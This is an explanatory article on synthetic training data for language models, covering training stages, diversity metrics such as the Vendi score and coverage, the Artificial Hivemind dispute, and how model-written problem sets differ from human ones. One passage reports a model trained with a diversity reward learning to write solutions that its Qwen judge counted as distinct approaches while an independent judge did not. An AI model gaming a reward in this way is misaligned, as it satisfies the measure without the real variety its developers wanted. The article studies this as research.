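# Synthetic training data written by language models: diversity, bias and the risk of narrowing what a model learns

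## What is synthetic training data, and where is it used?

Synthetic training data is text that a language model has written and that developers use to train another language model or a later version of the same one. It can consist of problems, answers or whole documents, and much of it is human text that a model has reworded. The model that writes the data is called the generator, and the model that learns from it is called the student. Developers now use synthetic data at every stage of training. Some openly documented models from 2026 were trained on trillions of tokens of it (a token is a word or part of a word).

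### The stages of training

Training begins with pre-training, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Each item is a document, such as an encyclopedia article, a forum thread or a file of program code. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives an unusually full view of the process because the team released the data and code behind a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. Pre-training used up to 5.9 trillion tokens. Mid-training, a shorter stretch of next-token prediction on selected material, used another 100 billion, of which about 57 billion came from sources the team labels synthetic. The result is a base model, which continues text fluently but follows instructions unreliably.

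In the next stage, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), each training item is a prompt paired with an answer, and the model learns to reproduce the answer token by token. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning*, write the goal as minimizing the average of −log π(y | x), where x is the prompt, y is the given answer, and π(y | x) is the probability that the model assigns to that answer. This quantity is a sum over every token of y, so wording and layout count as much as correctness. The smaller Olmo 3 reasoning model, with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), was trained on about 2.27 million such pairs.

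Many developers then add preference tuning, in which each training example has one prompt and two answers, one marked as better. The Olmo 3 team used 200,000 prompts. Alibaba's Qwen3 32B wrote the better answers, and the much smaller Qwen3 0.6B wrote the worse ones. The team used this pairing because further imitation of the larger model's answers had begun to make Olmo 3 worse, while training on the contrast between good and bad answers still improved it.

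The last stage is reinforcement learning (RL) with verifiable rewards. Each item pairs a problem with a way to check answers, such as a reference result or a set of software tests. The model writes several answers, called rollouts, to each problem. A program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. In the notation above, the goal is a high average reward r(x, y), with y sampled from the model itself. Olmo 3's dataset for this stage has 104,869 prompts, including some open-ended chat requests whose answers a second language model scores.

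A school math problem shows the difference between SFT and RL data. An adult's museum ticket costs 12 euros and a child's costs half as much. How much do two adults and three children pay? In an SFT set, the problem comes with a worked answer, which says that a child pays 6 euros, so three children pay 18, two adults pay 24, and the total is 42. The student model learns to write those steps in that order. In an RL set, the problem comes with only the final answer, 42. Suppose the model writes sixteen answers. One might follow the steps above, and another might use the fact that two adults cost as much as four children and multiply 7 by 6. Both score 1, as does a lucky guess of 42. An answer of 60, from charging everyone the adult price, scores 0.

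Real RL sets look much like this. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how an Amazon team took an open base model with 106 billion parameters through all the later stages of training. The first RL stage used 121,161 problems, 83.5% of which ask for a final answer that a program can compare with a reference answer, typically about five tokens long.

### What the generator writes, and for whom

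A model can write the problem, the answer or the document. Distinguishing these cases is useful because people may have written one part of an item and a model the other. For example, one collection in the Rufus-Air mix contains exam and olympiad problems written by people, with solutions written by the models DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B. Calling the whole collection "synthetic" obscures the fact that the variety in its questions came from people.

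In other datasets, a language model writes all of the text. To make a mid-training set named TinyMATH, Ettinger and colleagues started from the 7,500 training problems of MATH, a set of competition problems, and generated 100 similar problems for each. They then generated solutions as Python programs, followed by conversational texts discussing those solutions. The resulting dataset has 750,000 problems and 1.14 billion tokens in total, including the solutions and discussions. In a short trial that mixed equal parts of this text and web pages, the model's score on MATH rose by 13.2 points. Some gain was expected because the new problems imitate MATH's own training set, but the score on GSM8K, a separate set of school word problems, also rose by 13.9 points.

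Most synthetic documents are rewrites of existing ones. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) gives a typical instruction to the generator, which is to rewrite a web document as a full article with the same content, in the kind of English found on Wikipedia. The web document is the seed, a piece of text in the prompt that steers what the generator writes. The seed provides the content, and the generator chooses the phrasing.

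The relation between generator and student also varies. Often the generator is the stronger model, an arrangement called distillation, and the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) builds its account of synthetic data around it. The two can also be near equals. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI that wrote the answers in some of Rufus-Air's data, is about the same size as Rufus-Air, and the finished Rufus-Air scores above it on some tests and below it on others. The generator and student can also be the same model, as they always are in reinforcement learning and can be in fine-tuning. In its *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026), the Korean company Upstage describes feeding successful answers from early RL runs back into the SFT data.

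### Temperature, entropy and pass@k

At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and a program draws the next token from those probabilities. The sampling temperature, T, controls how strongly the draw favors likely tokens. The program raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to 1. For example, probabilities of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10 stay the same at T = 1 but become roughly 0.91, 0.07 and 0.02 at T = 0.5. As T approaches 0, the probability of drawing the most likely token approaches 1.

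Entropy measures how evenly the probability is spread across the tokens: H = −Σ p log₂ p, summed over the tokens. For the three tokens above, entropy is 1.16 bits at T = 1 and 0.51 bits at T = 0.5. The maximum for three tokens is 1.58 bits, when all are equally likely, and the minimum is zero, when one is certain. A model with low entropy writes much the same thing each time it is given the same prompt.

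Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. For example, suppose two models each answer ten problems eight times. Model A gets four problems right every time and the other six never, so 32 of its 80 answers are correct, and its pass@1 and pass@8 are both 40%. Model B gets three of its eight answers right on eight problems and none right on the other two. With 24 of 80 answers correct, its pass@1 is 30%, but its pass@8 is 80%. A user who takes the first answer is better off with A, although B can solve twice as many problems within eight tries.

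The two numbers can change by very different amounts. When Chang and colleagues trained their model with RL on programming problems, pass@1 on the benchmark LiveCodeBench rose from 68.6% to 75.9%, while pass@8 rose only from 85.1% to 87.4%. Most of the pass@1 gain seems to come from more reliably solving problems the model could already solve sometimes, and a smaller part from solving new ones.

### From bootstrapping to trillions of tokens

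The basic methods date from 2022. In Self-Instruct, Wang and colleagues had a pre-trained model write instructions and responses over repeated rounds to improve its own ability to follow instructions. In STaR, Zelikman and colleagues fine-tuned a model on reasoning it had written. *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* (2026) traces current work back to both. Whole synthetic documents followed in 2023 with Microsoft's phi-1.5, a 1.3-billion-parameter model that was trained mainly on machine-written textbooks and matched the scores of much larger models. Cosmopedia-1b, an open reproduction of this approach, followed a year later. According to *It's All Training* (2026), a study led by the French company PleIAs, both projects relied on a single template, the rewritten textbook, which put them at risk of a collapse in surface variety; later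 phi models added selected web text back in.

The quantities have since grown much larger. Upstage generated 4.5 trillion synthetic tokens for a pre-training corpus of 19.7 trillion. The synthetic share rose from 10% in the first phase to 64% later, as the team filtered the rest of the text more and more strictly. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes more than 8 trillion synthetic tokens, generated for a mix of 20 trillion, and the model was trained on 17 trillion tokens from that mix. About 6.5 trillion of the synthetic tokens were rephrased web pages, so people again supplied most of the underlying content.

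The Rufus-Air mix is a convenient example of fine-tuning data because all its sources are listed. It has 9.01 million examples from 17 public data sets, totalling 44.5 billion tokens. The model learns to reproduce only 27.0 billion of those tokens; the rest are questions, instructions and the output of software tools, which it reads as context.

| Category | Examples | Share of examples | Share of trained tokens |
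|---|---|---|---|
| General agent (tool use) | 3,568,388 | 39.6% | 14.2% |
| General chat | 1,599,070 | 17.7% | 12.2% |
| Science and engineering | 1,359,334 | 15.1% | 8.8% |
| Mathematics | 1,146,108 | 12.7% | 29.4% |
| Code | 792,807 | 8.8% | 15.7% |
| Coding agent | 549,222 | 6.1% | 19.7% |

The last two columns differ a good deal because the worked reasoning in mathematics and coding-agent examples is so long. These examples make up less than a fifth of the items but almost half of the text that the model learns to write. The Amazon team wrote none of these answers and ran no teacher model of its own at this stage. But other models, including DeepSeek-R1, QwQ-32B, GPT-OSS-120B and several versions of Qwen3, had already written many of them, so the data carried over whatever tendencies those models have. The mix worked well by ordinary measures. After SFT alone, the model scored 90.8%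 on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, compared with 84.2% for the finished model released by the base model's developer. It trailed that model by 5.7 points on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science.

### Why developers use it

Developers use synthetic data partly because human text is finite. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) presents it as a response to the exhaustion of usable real-world text. The shortage is much worse for most languages than for English. Upstage says it generates so much synthetic data because Korean accounts for only 0.8% of the indexed web. Licences limit the supply further. Ettinger and colleagues rebuilt one successful set of rewritten mathematics pages from scratch, with a different generator, because the original had licence restrictions they could not accept.

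The cost advantage of synthetic data matters most after pre-training, when the alternative is to pay people to write or grade answers, which is often slow. Developers can also generate data to address a specific gap in a model's abilities. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), a report from the chip maker NVIDIA, mentions an experiment in which adding synthetic legal text to a smaller model's pre-training data raised its average score on a set of legal tasks from 64.6% to 74.7%.

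Web pages seldom state a problem, the reasoning and a result that a program could verify. Reinforcement learning (RL) needs at least the problem and the verifiable result, so developers can have a model write both together. For one RL stage of Rufus-Air, a teacher model wrote instructions with two to six constraints each, along with a small Python function to test each constraint. An instruction might ask for three paragraphs, each under 40 words, with a certain word exactly once. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes a teacher model that reads extracts from company filings and writes questions a financial analyst might ask. The team checks that each question has an answer before using it.

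None of this means that synthetic text is inherently better than human text. Ettinger and colleagues tried several subsets of one large synthetic collection and kept only the question-and-answer subset, because the others did worse than natural data. *It's All Training* reports the boldest positive result, from models trained only on almost 80 billion synthetic tokens, seeded from about 58,000 Wikipedia articles. Its model of roughly 600 million parameters beat two otherwise identical models trained on human-written text by 16 to 17 points on multiple-choice tests. Some of that lead may come from format, since the synthetic corpus consists largely of question answering, while the rival models had only brief training in it. The synthetic-only models did poorly, compared with other small models, on tests that reward broad knowledge of the web, which the paper attributes to its restricted set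 of seeds.

The same team had trouble with the first step, generating questions. When they prompted one large model, its output shrank to a narrow range of phrasings and formats, even with rotating instructions. They instead trained a separate model to write questions on topics from the seed articles, and used a program to choose each question's type, style and complexity at random. *AutoSynth* (2025) lists limited diversity, inherited bias and factual error among the usual defects of data from a teacher model.

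A student model trained on such data may also become narrower, missing topics, phrasings and ways of solving problems that it would have learned from human text. Its average score can rise even as this happens, so the usual tests may not detect the problem.

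## How is the diversity of a data set measured?

Diversity is how much the items in a data set differ from one another. It has no single accepted measure, partly because problems can differ in wording, subject or the reasoning they require, and these do not always change together. Three problems show this: (1) A museum ticket costs 12 euros. How much do 5 tickets cost? (2) Each crate holds 12 apples. How many apples are in 5 crates? (3) Each crate holds 12 apples. In how many ways can you pick 5 apples from one crate? The first two share few words but are both solved by multiplying 12 by 5. The third is worded much like the second but requires counting combinations.

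### Words and phrases

The simplest measures count repeated wording. One of them, distinct-n, is the number of different n-grams (runs of n consecutive words) in a data set divided by the total number of n-grams. *Evals for Diversity in Synthetic Data* (Chaudhary, 2025) gives the example of the phrases "As an AI language model" and "As an AI model", which together contain nine words, five of them different, so distinct-1 is 5/9, or 0.56.

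The compression ratio detects the same kind of repetition and is quicker to compute on a large data set. A file compressor such as gzip replaces repeated strings with short references, so repetitive text shrinks more. The ratio is the original size divided by the compressed size, so a higher ratio means less diversity. Chaudhary's list of one "Call an Uber" and 100 copies of "Play the music" has a ratio of 16.3. Ordinary news summaries have ratios between about 2.3 and 2.7.

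Both scores depend on length, because longer texts reuse more common words. Shaib, Barrow and colleagues (2024), in *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity*, compared news articles with summaries of them. The articles averaged 452 words and had a compression ratio of 2.62, while GPT-4's summaries averaged 55 words and had a ratio of 2.36. A lower ratio indicates more varied text, but the difference in length makes this comparison between GPT-4 and journalists misleading. Human-written summaries of about the same length as GPT-4's had a ratio of 2.28, and when the researchers cut all the summaries to equal length, the models' summaries were less diverse than the human-written ones.

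Even at equal lengths, word counts don't measure meaning. By word counts, the ticket problem and the first crate problem are very different, while the two crate problems are similar. Guo, Shang and Clavel (2025) also point out in *Benchmarking Linguistic Diversity of Large Language Models* that an untrained model stringing together random tokens can have high lexical diversity. A diversity score is therefore useful only for text that has already passed a quality check.

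### Similarity of meaning

To compare meanings, researchers use an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers called a vector. The model is trained so that texts with similar meanings have vectors that point in similar directions. The cosine similarity of two vectors u and v is u·v / (|u||v|), which equals 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Averaging this similarity over all pairs of texts gives one number for the whole data set, and a lower average means more diversity.

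Average pairwise similarity is popular because it is easy to compute, but it does not show how similarity is distributed among the pairs. Suppose a set has three copies of one problem and a fourth, unrelated problem. Three of the six pairs have a similarity of 1 and three have a similarity of 0, so the mean is 0.5. Four different problems, each moderately similar to all the others, can have the same mean, although a student model would get more variety from them.

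The Vendi score keeps more of this information. Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, adapted it from ecology, where researchers describe a population by its effective number of species. A forest with a hundred species, one of which accounts for nearly all the trees, has an effective number close to 1. To apply the idea to text, one first fills an n × n matrix with the similarity of every pair of items, with 1s on the diagonal, and divides it by n. The eigenvalues of the result, λ₁ to λₙ, are never negative and sum to 1. They can be read as the shares of the data that lie along separate directions. The score is the exponential of their entropy:

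Vendi score = exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ)

The logarithm is natural. If all n items are identical, one eigenvalue is 1 and the score is 1. If every pair has a similarity of 0, each eigenvalue is 1/n and the score is n.

If every pair among four problems has similarity s, one eigenvalue is (1 + 3s)/4 and the other three are (1 − s)/4. With s = 0.8, the eigenvalues are 0.85, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.05. Their entropy is 0.59, so the Vendi score is about 1.8, meaning the four problems are about as varied as 1.8 completely dissimilar ones. With s = 0.5, the eigenvalues are 0.625, 0.125, 0.125 and 0.125, and the score is about 2.9. The set with three copies and one unrelated problem also has a mean similarity of 0.5, but its eigenvalues are 0.75, 0.25, 0 and 0, and its score is about 1.8.

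The Vendi score depends on the similarity function, which Friedman and Dieng let the user choose. This makes the score flexible, but if the function responds mainly to phrasing, the score will mainly measure diversity of phrasing.

In *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) tested 21 of these measures on sets of 10,000 sentences from English Wikipedia. They varied one property at a time: the number of topics, how evenly the sentences were spread over them, or how far apart the topics were. They then checked whether each measure put the sets in the right order. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ordering, the Vendi score averaged 0.77. The best measure, Graph Entropy, which uses a network built from the embeddings, averaged 0.88. Mean pairwise distance, the most common choice, did much worse. Its correlation on real text was about half its correlation on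 simulated data. No measure responded to only one of the three properties.

The results also depended on the embedding model. With one model, mean pairwise distance was poor at detecting both the number of topics and their evenness. With another it was reasonable at both, and with a third it was good only at detecting evenness. The test used single sentences, so it is weak evidence about worked solutions that run to hundreds of words.

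### Clusters and topics

A language model can also sort texts into groups directly. In *On the Diversity of Synthetic Data*, Chen, Waheed and colleagues (2024) give a model a batch of samples and have it write criteria for grouping them. The model then forms clusters, gives reasons for each and checks them. The score for one batch is the number of clusters divided by the number of samples per cluster, and the final score is the average over many batches. For example, ten problems in five clusters of two would score 5/2 = 2.5, and the same ten in two clusters of five would score 2/5 = 0.4.

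Another option is to train a small classifier on human judgements. Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025) did this for *NoveltyBench*, a test of how many different answers a model gives to one request. According to *Creative Preference Optimization* (2025), people labeled 1,100 pairs of answers as equivalent or different, and the team trained a classifier on 1,000 of them. The score is the number of groups of equivalent answers that the classifier finds among k samples.

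These methods come closer to measuring what people mean by different ideas, but the results depend on how the problems are sorted. One model might put all ticket problems together, and another might separate them by currency. Counting topic labels has a similar weakness, because a thousand problems about buying tickets and a thousand covering ratios, rates and remainders may both be labelled just "arithmetic". Labels can also overstate diversity, since a set can use a hundred settings but repeat the same few skills, which is a risk when a model writes its own problems. Counting labels also ignores balance, since a topic with one problem counts as much as a topic with a thousand.

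### Diversity and coverage

Coverage is how much of a target range, such as a list of topics, skills or difficulty levels, a data set reaches. Unlike the measures described so far, it compares the data with what the student model is supposed to learn.

Suppose a developer wants school problems in arithmetic, algebra, geometry and probability, and the generator writes equal numbers in the first three and none in probability. If the problems vary in setting, wording and difficulty, most diversity scores will be high, even though the student model gets no practice in probability. Let two problems have a similarity of 1 if they share a topic and 0 otherwise. The set then has a Vendi score of 3. If the developer adds as many chess puzzles as there are problems in each topic, the score rises to 4, the same as for a set with all four intended topics, but the data still covers only three of them.

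Measuring coverage requires a reference, either a list of what the data should contain or a sample of data that already contains it. Wang, Manole and colleagues (2026), in *Fidelity-Diversity Metrics for Text*, use a reference data set. Their "diversity" is relative to that reference, so it is coverage in the sense used here. They first calculate the average distance from each part of the new data to the nearest part of the reference. This is small if everything in the new data resembles something in the reference, even if it all resembles the same thing. They then calculate the smallest average distance that the new data's weight must move to match the reference's whole distribution. The difference between the two distances, Δ, reflects parts of the reference that are underrepresented or missing in the new data. The coverage score is exp(−Δ/κ), where κ is the average distance between two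 random draws from the reference. The score is 1 when there are no such gaps.

If the reference in the school example has the four topics in equal amounts, each at a distance of 1 from the others, then κ is 0.75. The set that lacks the topic of probability matches existing topics exactly, so its nearest-neighbor distance is 0. But a quarter of its weight has to move to probability, so Δ is 0.25 and its coverage score is exp(−1/3), or 0.72. A set of arithmetic alone would score 0.37. Wang and colleagues also report that lower scores on synthetic versions of GSM8K, the set of school word problems, were associated with lower accuracy after fine-tuning.

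A reference data set has its own gaps. If the human data contains no probability problems, a synthetic set can match it perfectly and contain none either.

### Phrasing and approach in mathematics

In mathematics, the variety that matters most is often in how a problem is solved. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, tested whether the usual diversity measures detect it. They count two correct solutions as different approaches if they differ meaningfully in their mathematical tools (algebra or geometry), in how they set the problem up, or in their viewpoint (coordinates or classical geometry). Seventeen annotators with engineering-related degrees judged 80 pairs of solutions to 20 competition problems, with two annotators for each pair. The two annotators agreed on 80% of pairs overall, 91% in algebra and 67% in both geometry and counting problems, so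 even people sometimes find it hard to decide whether two approaches differ.

The standard measures often got these pairs wrong. Correct solutions to a problem share a lot of text even when their approaches differ, because they restate the same conditions and format the answer the same way. Small changes of notation also have a large effect. Rewriting lines such as y = mx + b as mx − y + b = 0 made solutions with the same approach score as less similar, on both word overlap and embedding distance, than solutions with different approaches.

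To work at a larger scale, the team had GPT-5.2 cluster solutions by approach. Its labels matched the human labels on 85% of pairs, and differed on only two of the 64 pairs where the annotators had agreed. The team then tested five diversity measures on pairs of equal-sized solution sets, where one set contained one more approach than the other. The measures usually distinguished one approach from two, but were much less reliable at distinguishing two from three or three from four.

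This matters for training because developers sometimes reward a model for varied answers. Lee and colleagues trained two small Qwen2.5 models on competition problems with GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), an RL method that scores each rollout against the others for the same problem. They also tried methods that add a bonus for diversity. DQO measures diversity with embeddings, and the two versions of DIVER measure it by wording or by the equations used. The table shows accuracy on olympiad problems and the average number of different approaches among 16 correct solutions to a problem.

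| Training | 3B model: pass@1 | 3B model: approaches | 7B model: pass@1 | 7B model: approaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 15.2% | 2.30 | 19.1% | 1.96 |
| GRPO, no diversity bonus | 27.8% | 1.79 | 37.1% | 1.76 |
| DQO, embedding bonus | 26.5% | 1.85 | 31.9% | 1.51 |
| DIVER, wording bonus | 28.2% | 1.52 | 38.4% | 1.52 |
| DIVER, equation bonus | 29.3% | 1.88 | 39.4% | 1.57 |

In every case, accuracy rose and the number of approaches fell. The 7B model used fewer approaches after training with any of the three bonuses than after plain GRPO. The wording bonus made the wording more varied, but 80.6% of that gain came from bigger differences between solutions that used the same approach.

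Directly rewarding the number of approaches did not fix this. A Qwen model counted the approaches during training of the 3B model. By the count of GPT-5.2, which took no part in the training, the number fell to between 1.4 and 1.5, below the 1.79 for plain GRPO. The trained model had learned to write solutions that the Qwen judge put in separate clusters but GPT-5.2 did not. A measure that works well for inspecting data can therefore work badly as a training target.

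The loss matters in practice because, for the same number of attempts, sets that covered more approaches did better on pass@k and on methods that select one answer from several. This result may not carry over to much larger models, and counting approaches only makes sense for problems that allow several. About half of the problems in an olympiad benchmark passed the team's filter for such problems, compared with 0.7% of GSM8K.

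### The Artificial Hivemind dispute

A mean similarity of 0.8 between answers is hard to interpret without knowing what varied answers would score. Conclusions can depend heavily on this baseline, as in a dispute over how varied the answers to a single open-ended prompt are. The dispute is relevant to data generation because developers often send a generator the same prompt thousands of times.

For *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang, Chai and colleagues took 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations and sampled 50 answers to each from more than 70 models. In 79% of cases, the mean cosine similarity among one model's answers to one request was above 0.8, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 for randomly paired answers from the whole pool. Different models also gave similar answers, with average similarities from 0.71 to 0.82, and two Qwen models produced the same nine-word motto for a social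 media page. When 25 models wrote metaphors about time, the answers fell into two main clusters, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". A sampling method meant to increase diversity still left 61.2% of pairs above 0.8, and the team argued for changes to training.

The most serious objection in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) is to the baseline of random pairs. Most of these pairs answer different requests and have no topic in common, so any two sensible answers to the same request would look similar by comparison. Schaeffer and colleagues instead compared answers to the same request that express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Using answers from 43 of the original models, they found a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72 for such pairs, with 20% to 32% of them above 0.8. The original 61.2% is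 two to three times as high, so an effect remains, but it is much smaller than the comparison with random pairs suggests. The new baseline may be too strict, because it consists of model-written answers and so includes any style the models share that makes different ideas look alike.

The evidence for two clusters is weaker. They came from a plot that reduces the embeddings to two dimensions, and in a repeat with 15 newer models and 12 topics, two dimensions captured only 25% to 41% of the variation. Clustering the embeddings using far more dimensions gave 22 to 41 groups per topic. Schaeffer and colleagues also had a language model label what each answer compared time to. Of the original 43 models' answers, 90.2% used a river and only 3.3% used weaving. The answers therefore mostly shared one metaphor rather than splitting between two, which still shows little variety. Time was also among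 the least varied of the 12 topics, so it is a poor example to generalize from.

Their last objection is that the original study tested a sampling method but no changes to the prompt. Asking the models to write as a poet known for startling imagery raised the effective number of dimensions in the pooled embeddings from 44 to 120. This measure is calculated much like the Vendi score. The increase weakens the argument that only training can help. But when a language model labeled the ideas, their effective number rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, a change small enough to be chance. Much of the gain from prompting may therefore be in phrasing rather than ideas, a gap that Lee and colleagues also found in mathematics.

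One version of *Artificial Hivemind* is worded more cautiously than the passages its critics quote. It describes the clusters as two visible regions in a two-dimensional plot, says that random pairs are not a matched baseline, and calls training one part of a broader solution.

Neither study compared the models with people. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers in a small pilot, but suspected that most of the answers they had paid for came from language models. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (Davey, Adelöw and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by using existing answers written by volunteers. The study chose 390 prompts in 13 languages, most with about three human answers, and sampled 50 answers to each from 23 open-weight models. The mean similarity was 0.857 between answers from the same model, 0.750 between answers from different models, and 0.657 between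 answers from different people.

The most striking gap, between 0.857 and 0.657, compares one model answering 50 times with several people answering once each. One person answering 50 times might be repetitive too. Comparing different models with different people is fairer, and gives a gap of 0.093. The models' answers were more alike than the human answers in 12 of the 13 languages, and less alike in Basque.

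Davey and colleagues found that the larger gap held with three embedding models, with a simple count of shared character sequences, and after they cut every answer to 500 characters. They report the fairer comparison with only one embedding model and without the length cut, although the models' answers were on average about four times as long as the human ones. Some of the 0.093 gap could come from length and format. Incoherent text also distorts the scores. The smallest models looked unusually diverse in Japanese and Basque because they were writing gibberish.

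Despite the criticism, it seems likely that different models answer open-ended requests more alike than different people do, and that a single model repeats itself more than a group of models does. The size of the difference in ideas, as opposed to wording and format, is unknown, because nobody has yet checked these scores against human judgements on a wide range of real requests. The within-model figure, 0.857, is the relevant one for a developer who generates data with one model and one prompt. The drop to 0.750 between models suggests that using several generators would recover some of the missing variety, though probably not all.

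## How do problem sets written by models differ from those written by people?

When a model is given the same request many times, the problems it writes are usually more alike than problems people write for the same purpose. They also test fewer skills, often use more words, and sometimes come with wrong answers. The size of these differences depends heavily on the prompt, and a model that follows a detailed plan can cover some subjects more fully than the available human-written sets.

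### Skills in school mathematics

The most detailed comparison, *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (Tan, Nam and colleagues, 2026), used 1,477 practice problems from Illustrative Mathematics, an open American curriculum. The problems cover 20 units, from grade 6 to the second year of high-school algebra. Six models wrote problems for the same units. Each prompt summarized a unit's learning objectives and asked for a single practice problem. The study also compared models' feedback on student essays with 3,021 comments by 61 experienced teachers. It measured diversity only among items that passed basic quality checks.

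The study measured similarity in wording with Self-BLEU, the average overlap between pairs of problems in runs of up to three words. It equals 1 if all the problems are identical. The human problems scored 0.39 and the models' problems scored between 0.68 and 0.93, which is 73% to 136% higher. The models' problems were also 41% to 112% more similar in meaning, as measured with embeddings. The models' essay comments were 45% to 98% more similar in wording than people's and 27% to 50% more similar in meaning. An earlier version of the study, *Can Large Language Models Match Human Diversity in Educational Content Generation?*, reported that the models' writing was on average 67% to 81% more similar in wording across the two tasks.

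Some of the variety among math problems written by people is superficial. When the team masked names, numbers and variables with placeholders, the overlap among these problems rose from 0.39 to 0.60. The models' scores rose much less because they were already high, so their excess over the human score shrank to between 25% and 56%. In essay comments, masking quotations and suggested wording instead increased the models' excess similarity in meaning, to between 48% and 59%.

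The problems differ more clearly in the skills they test. A language model sorted them by what the student has to do, and its labels matched human ones in 88% of a sample. About 49% of the human problems ask for a computation, such as solving 3x + 5 = 20, compared with 81% of the models' problems. Computations and tasks that ask the student to construct something, such as a dot plot, together make up about 96% of the models' problems. Less than 1% ask students to analyze someone's reasoning, for example to explain why 4(x + 3) is not 4x + 3, and less than 1% ask them to connect two representations, such as matching equations to graphs. The essay comments show the same tendency. Mechanical fixes are the most common request in the teachers' comments, at 48%, and appear in 73% of the models' comments.

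The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models. The curriculum writers wrote problems for individual lessons and presumably knew what else was in the set, while the models had only a summary of the whole unit and wrote each problem without access to the previous ones. The team also removed duplicates from the human set before measuring it.

Tan and colleagues therefore tried two prompts for generating 20 problems at once. In the first, they asked the model to sample from the full range of possible answers and estimate the probability of each. In the second, they asked for answers that represent diverse instructional values. The table compares the word overlap for the original prompt and the second new prompt. Lower numbers mean more variety.

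| Writer | One problem per request | 20 diverse problems | One per request, masked | 20 diverse, masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.39 | – | 0.60 | – |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.85 | 0.56 | 0.88 | 0.69 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.80 | 0.47 | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 0.68 | 0.51 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.93 | 0.78 | 0.94 | 0.90 |

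The new prompt helped the stronger models a lot. Gemini's masked overlap matched the human figure, and its problems were no more alike in meaning than the human ones. But with the diversity prompts, the share of computation problems fell only from 81% to 64%, and problems about analyzing reasoning or connecting representations stayed as rare as before. Much of the gain came from new vocabulary and numbers, and people still used a wider range of contexts and objects. The earlier version of the study, which classified the mathematics problems by instructional objective and context instead of by task, also concluded that prompting mainly changed surface features.

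Training on human problems did not fix this imbalance either. The team fine-tuned the two smallest models on the human problems from half of the units and tested them on the other half. Computation and construction problems still made up 96% of the acceptable ones. Preference tuning, with a human problem as the better answer in each pair, gave the same result. It also reduced quality in one model, Llama 3.1 8B, with only 76% of its problems then solvable. The models were small and there were few training problems, so this is weak evidence about what more human data could achieve.

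Including examples in the prompt may do more to make the problems varied. In *EDUMATH*, Christ, Molitz and colleagues (2025) gave several models eight example problems for each standard in the Virginia curriculum for grades 3 to 5. They measured similarity with BERTScore, which compares texts word by word using embeddings and gives more similar texts a higher score. The problems in ASDIV, a human-written collection, scored 73.6 against one another. Problems from three versions of GPT-4 scored 75.0 to 75.3, and those from four open models scored 76.1 to 77.2. A 12-billion-parameter model that the team trained on teacher-approved problems reached 74.5. BERTScore varies within a narrow range, so these gaps may be larger than they look. But human-written sets differ by as much. SVAMP, which people made by varying existing problems, scored 75.9, so it is more repetitive than the GPT-4 problems.

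### Originality in programming problems

In programming contests, experienced problem setters can judge whether a problem contains a new idea. In *AutoCode*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2025) gave a model a random problem from the contest site Codeforces and asked it to make a new one by adding, removing or changing conditions. All eight human setters the team interviewed said they also often start from an existing problem.

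After automatic checks for correctness, experts judged that 23% of the generated problems had a novel or creative design and that 3.2% were good enough for the leading international contests. The model mostly combined known algorithms or placed them in familiar settings, and seldom wrote problems that require a new way of thinking. Its problems also depended more on specific knowledge and laborious programming than on a clever observation. The 3.2% has no human baseline because the experts did not grade a matching set of first drafts by people, many of which would presumably also fall short of contest standard.

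The prompt, which was to modify an existing problem, probably explains part of this result. The prompt cannot explain all of it, since human setters who also start by modifying an existing problem sometimes arrive at new ideas.

### Topics and what people actually ask

A synthetic set can cover more topics than a human one and still have them in the wrong proportions. *Beyond Benchmark Scores* (2026) compares 1,851 synthetic questions for a university's question-answering system with 322 questions from students. The synthetic questions drew on 165 sources. The student questions that the university's documents could answer drew on 53, and a quarter of them depended on a single source, the academic calendar. Class schedules were the subject of 27.0% of all student questions but only 8.3% of synthetic ones. Questions classified as being about the academic calendar made up 7.5% of the student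 set and none of the synthetic set.

The synthetic set was much larger, but the mismatch remained when it was reduced to the same size. The mismatch matters if the model is meant to answer the questions students are likely to ask, because the synthetic set gives too little practice on the most common ones. But the synthetic set is better for teaching a model everything in the university's documents, because it covers more of them.

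Longer interactions show a similar mismatch. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) compares 24 simulated users, all based on language models, with real users in coding and writing tasks. The simulators behaved very differently from real users, failing to reproduce some common behaviors and showing others that real users did not.

### Length and wording

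Model-written text is often longer than human text written for the same purpose. Schaffelder and Gatt (2025), in *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, measured this for answers rather than problems. They had 12 models answer questions from Dolly, a collection of about 15,000 questions with human-written answers. The models' answers were about three times as long on average (243 compared with 79). They were also less lexically diverse, scoring 79.6 compared with 89.2 for the human answers, where the score is 100 × (1 − Self-BLEU).

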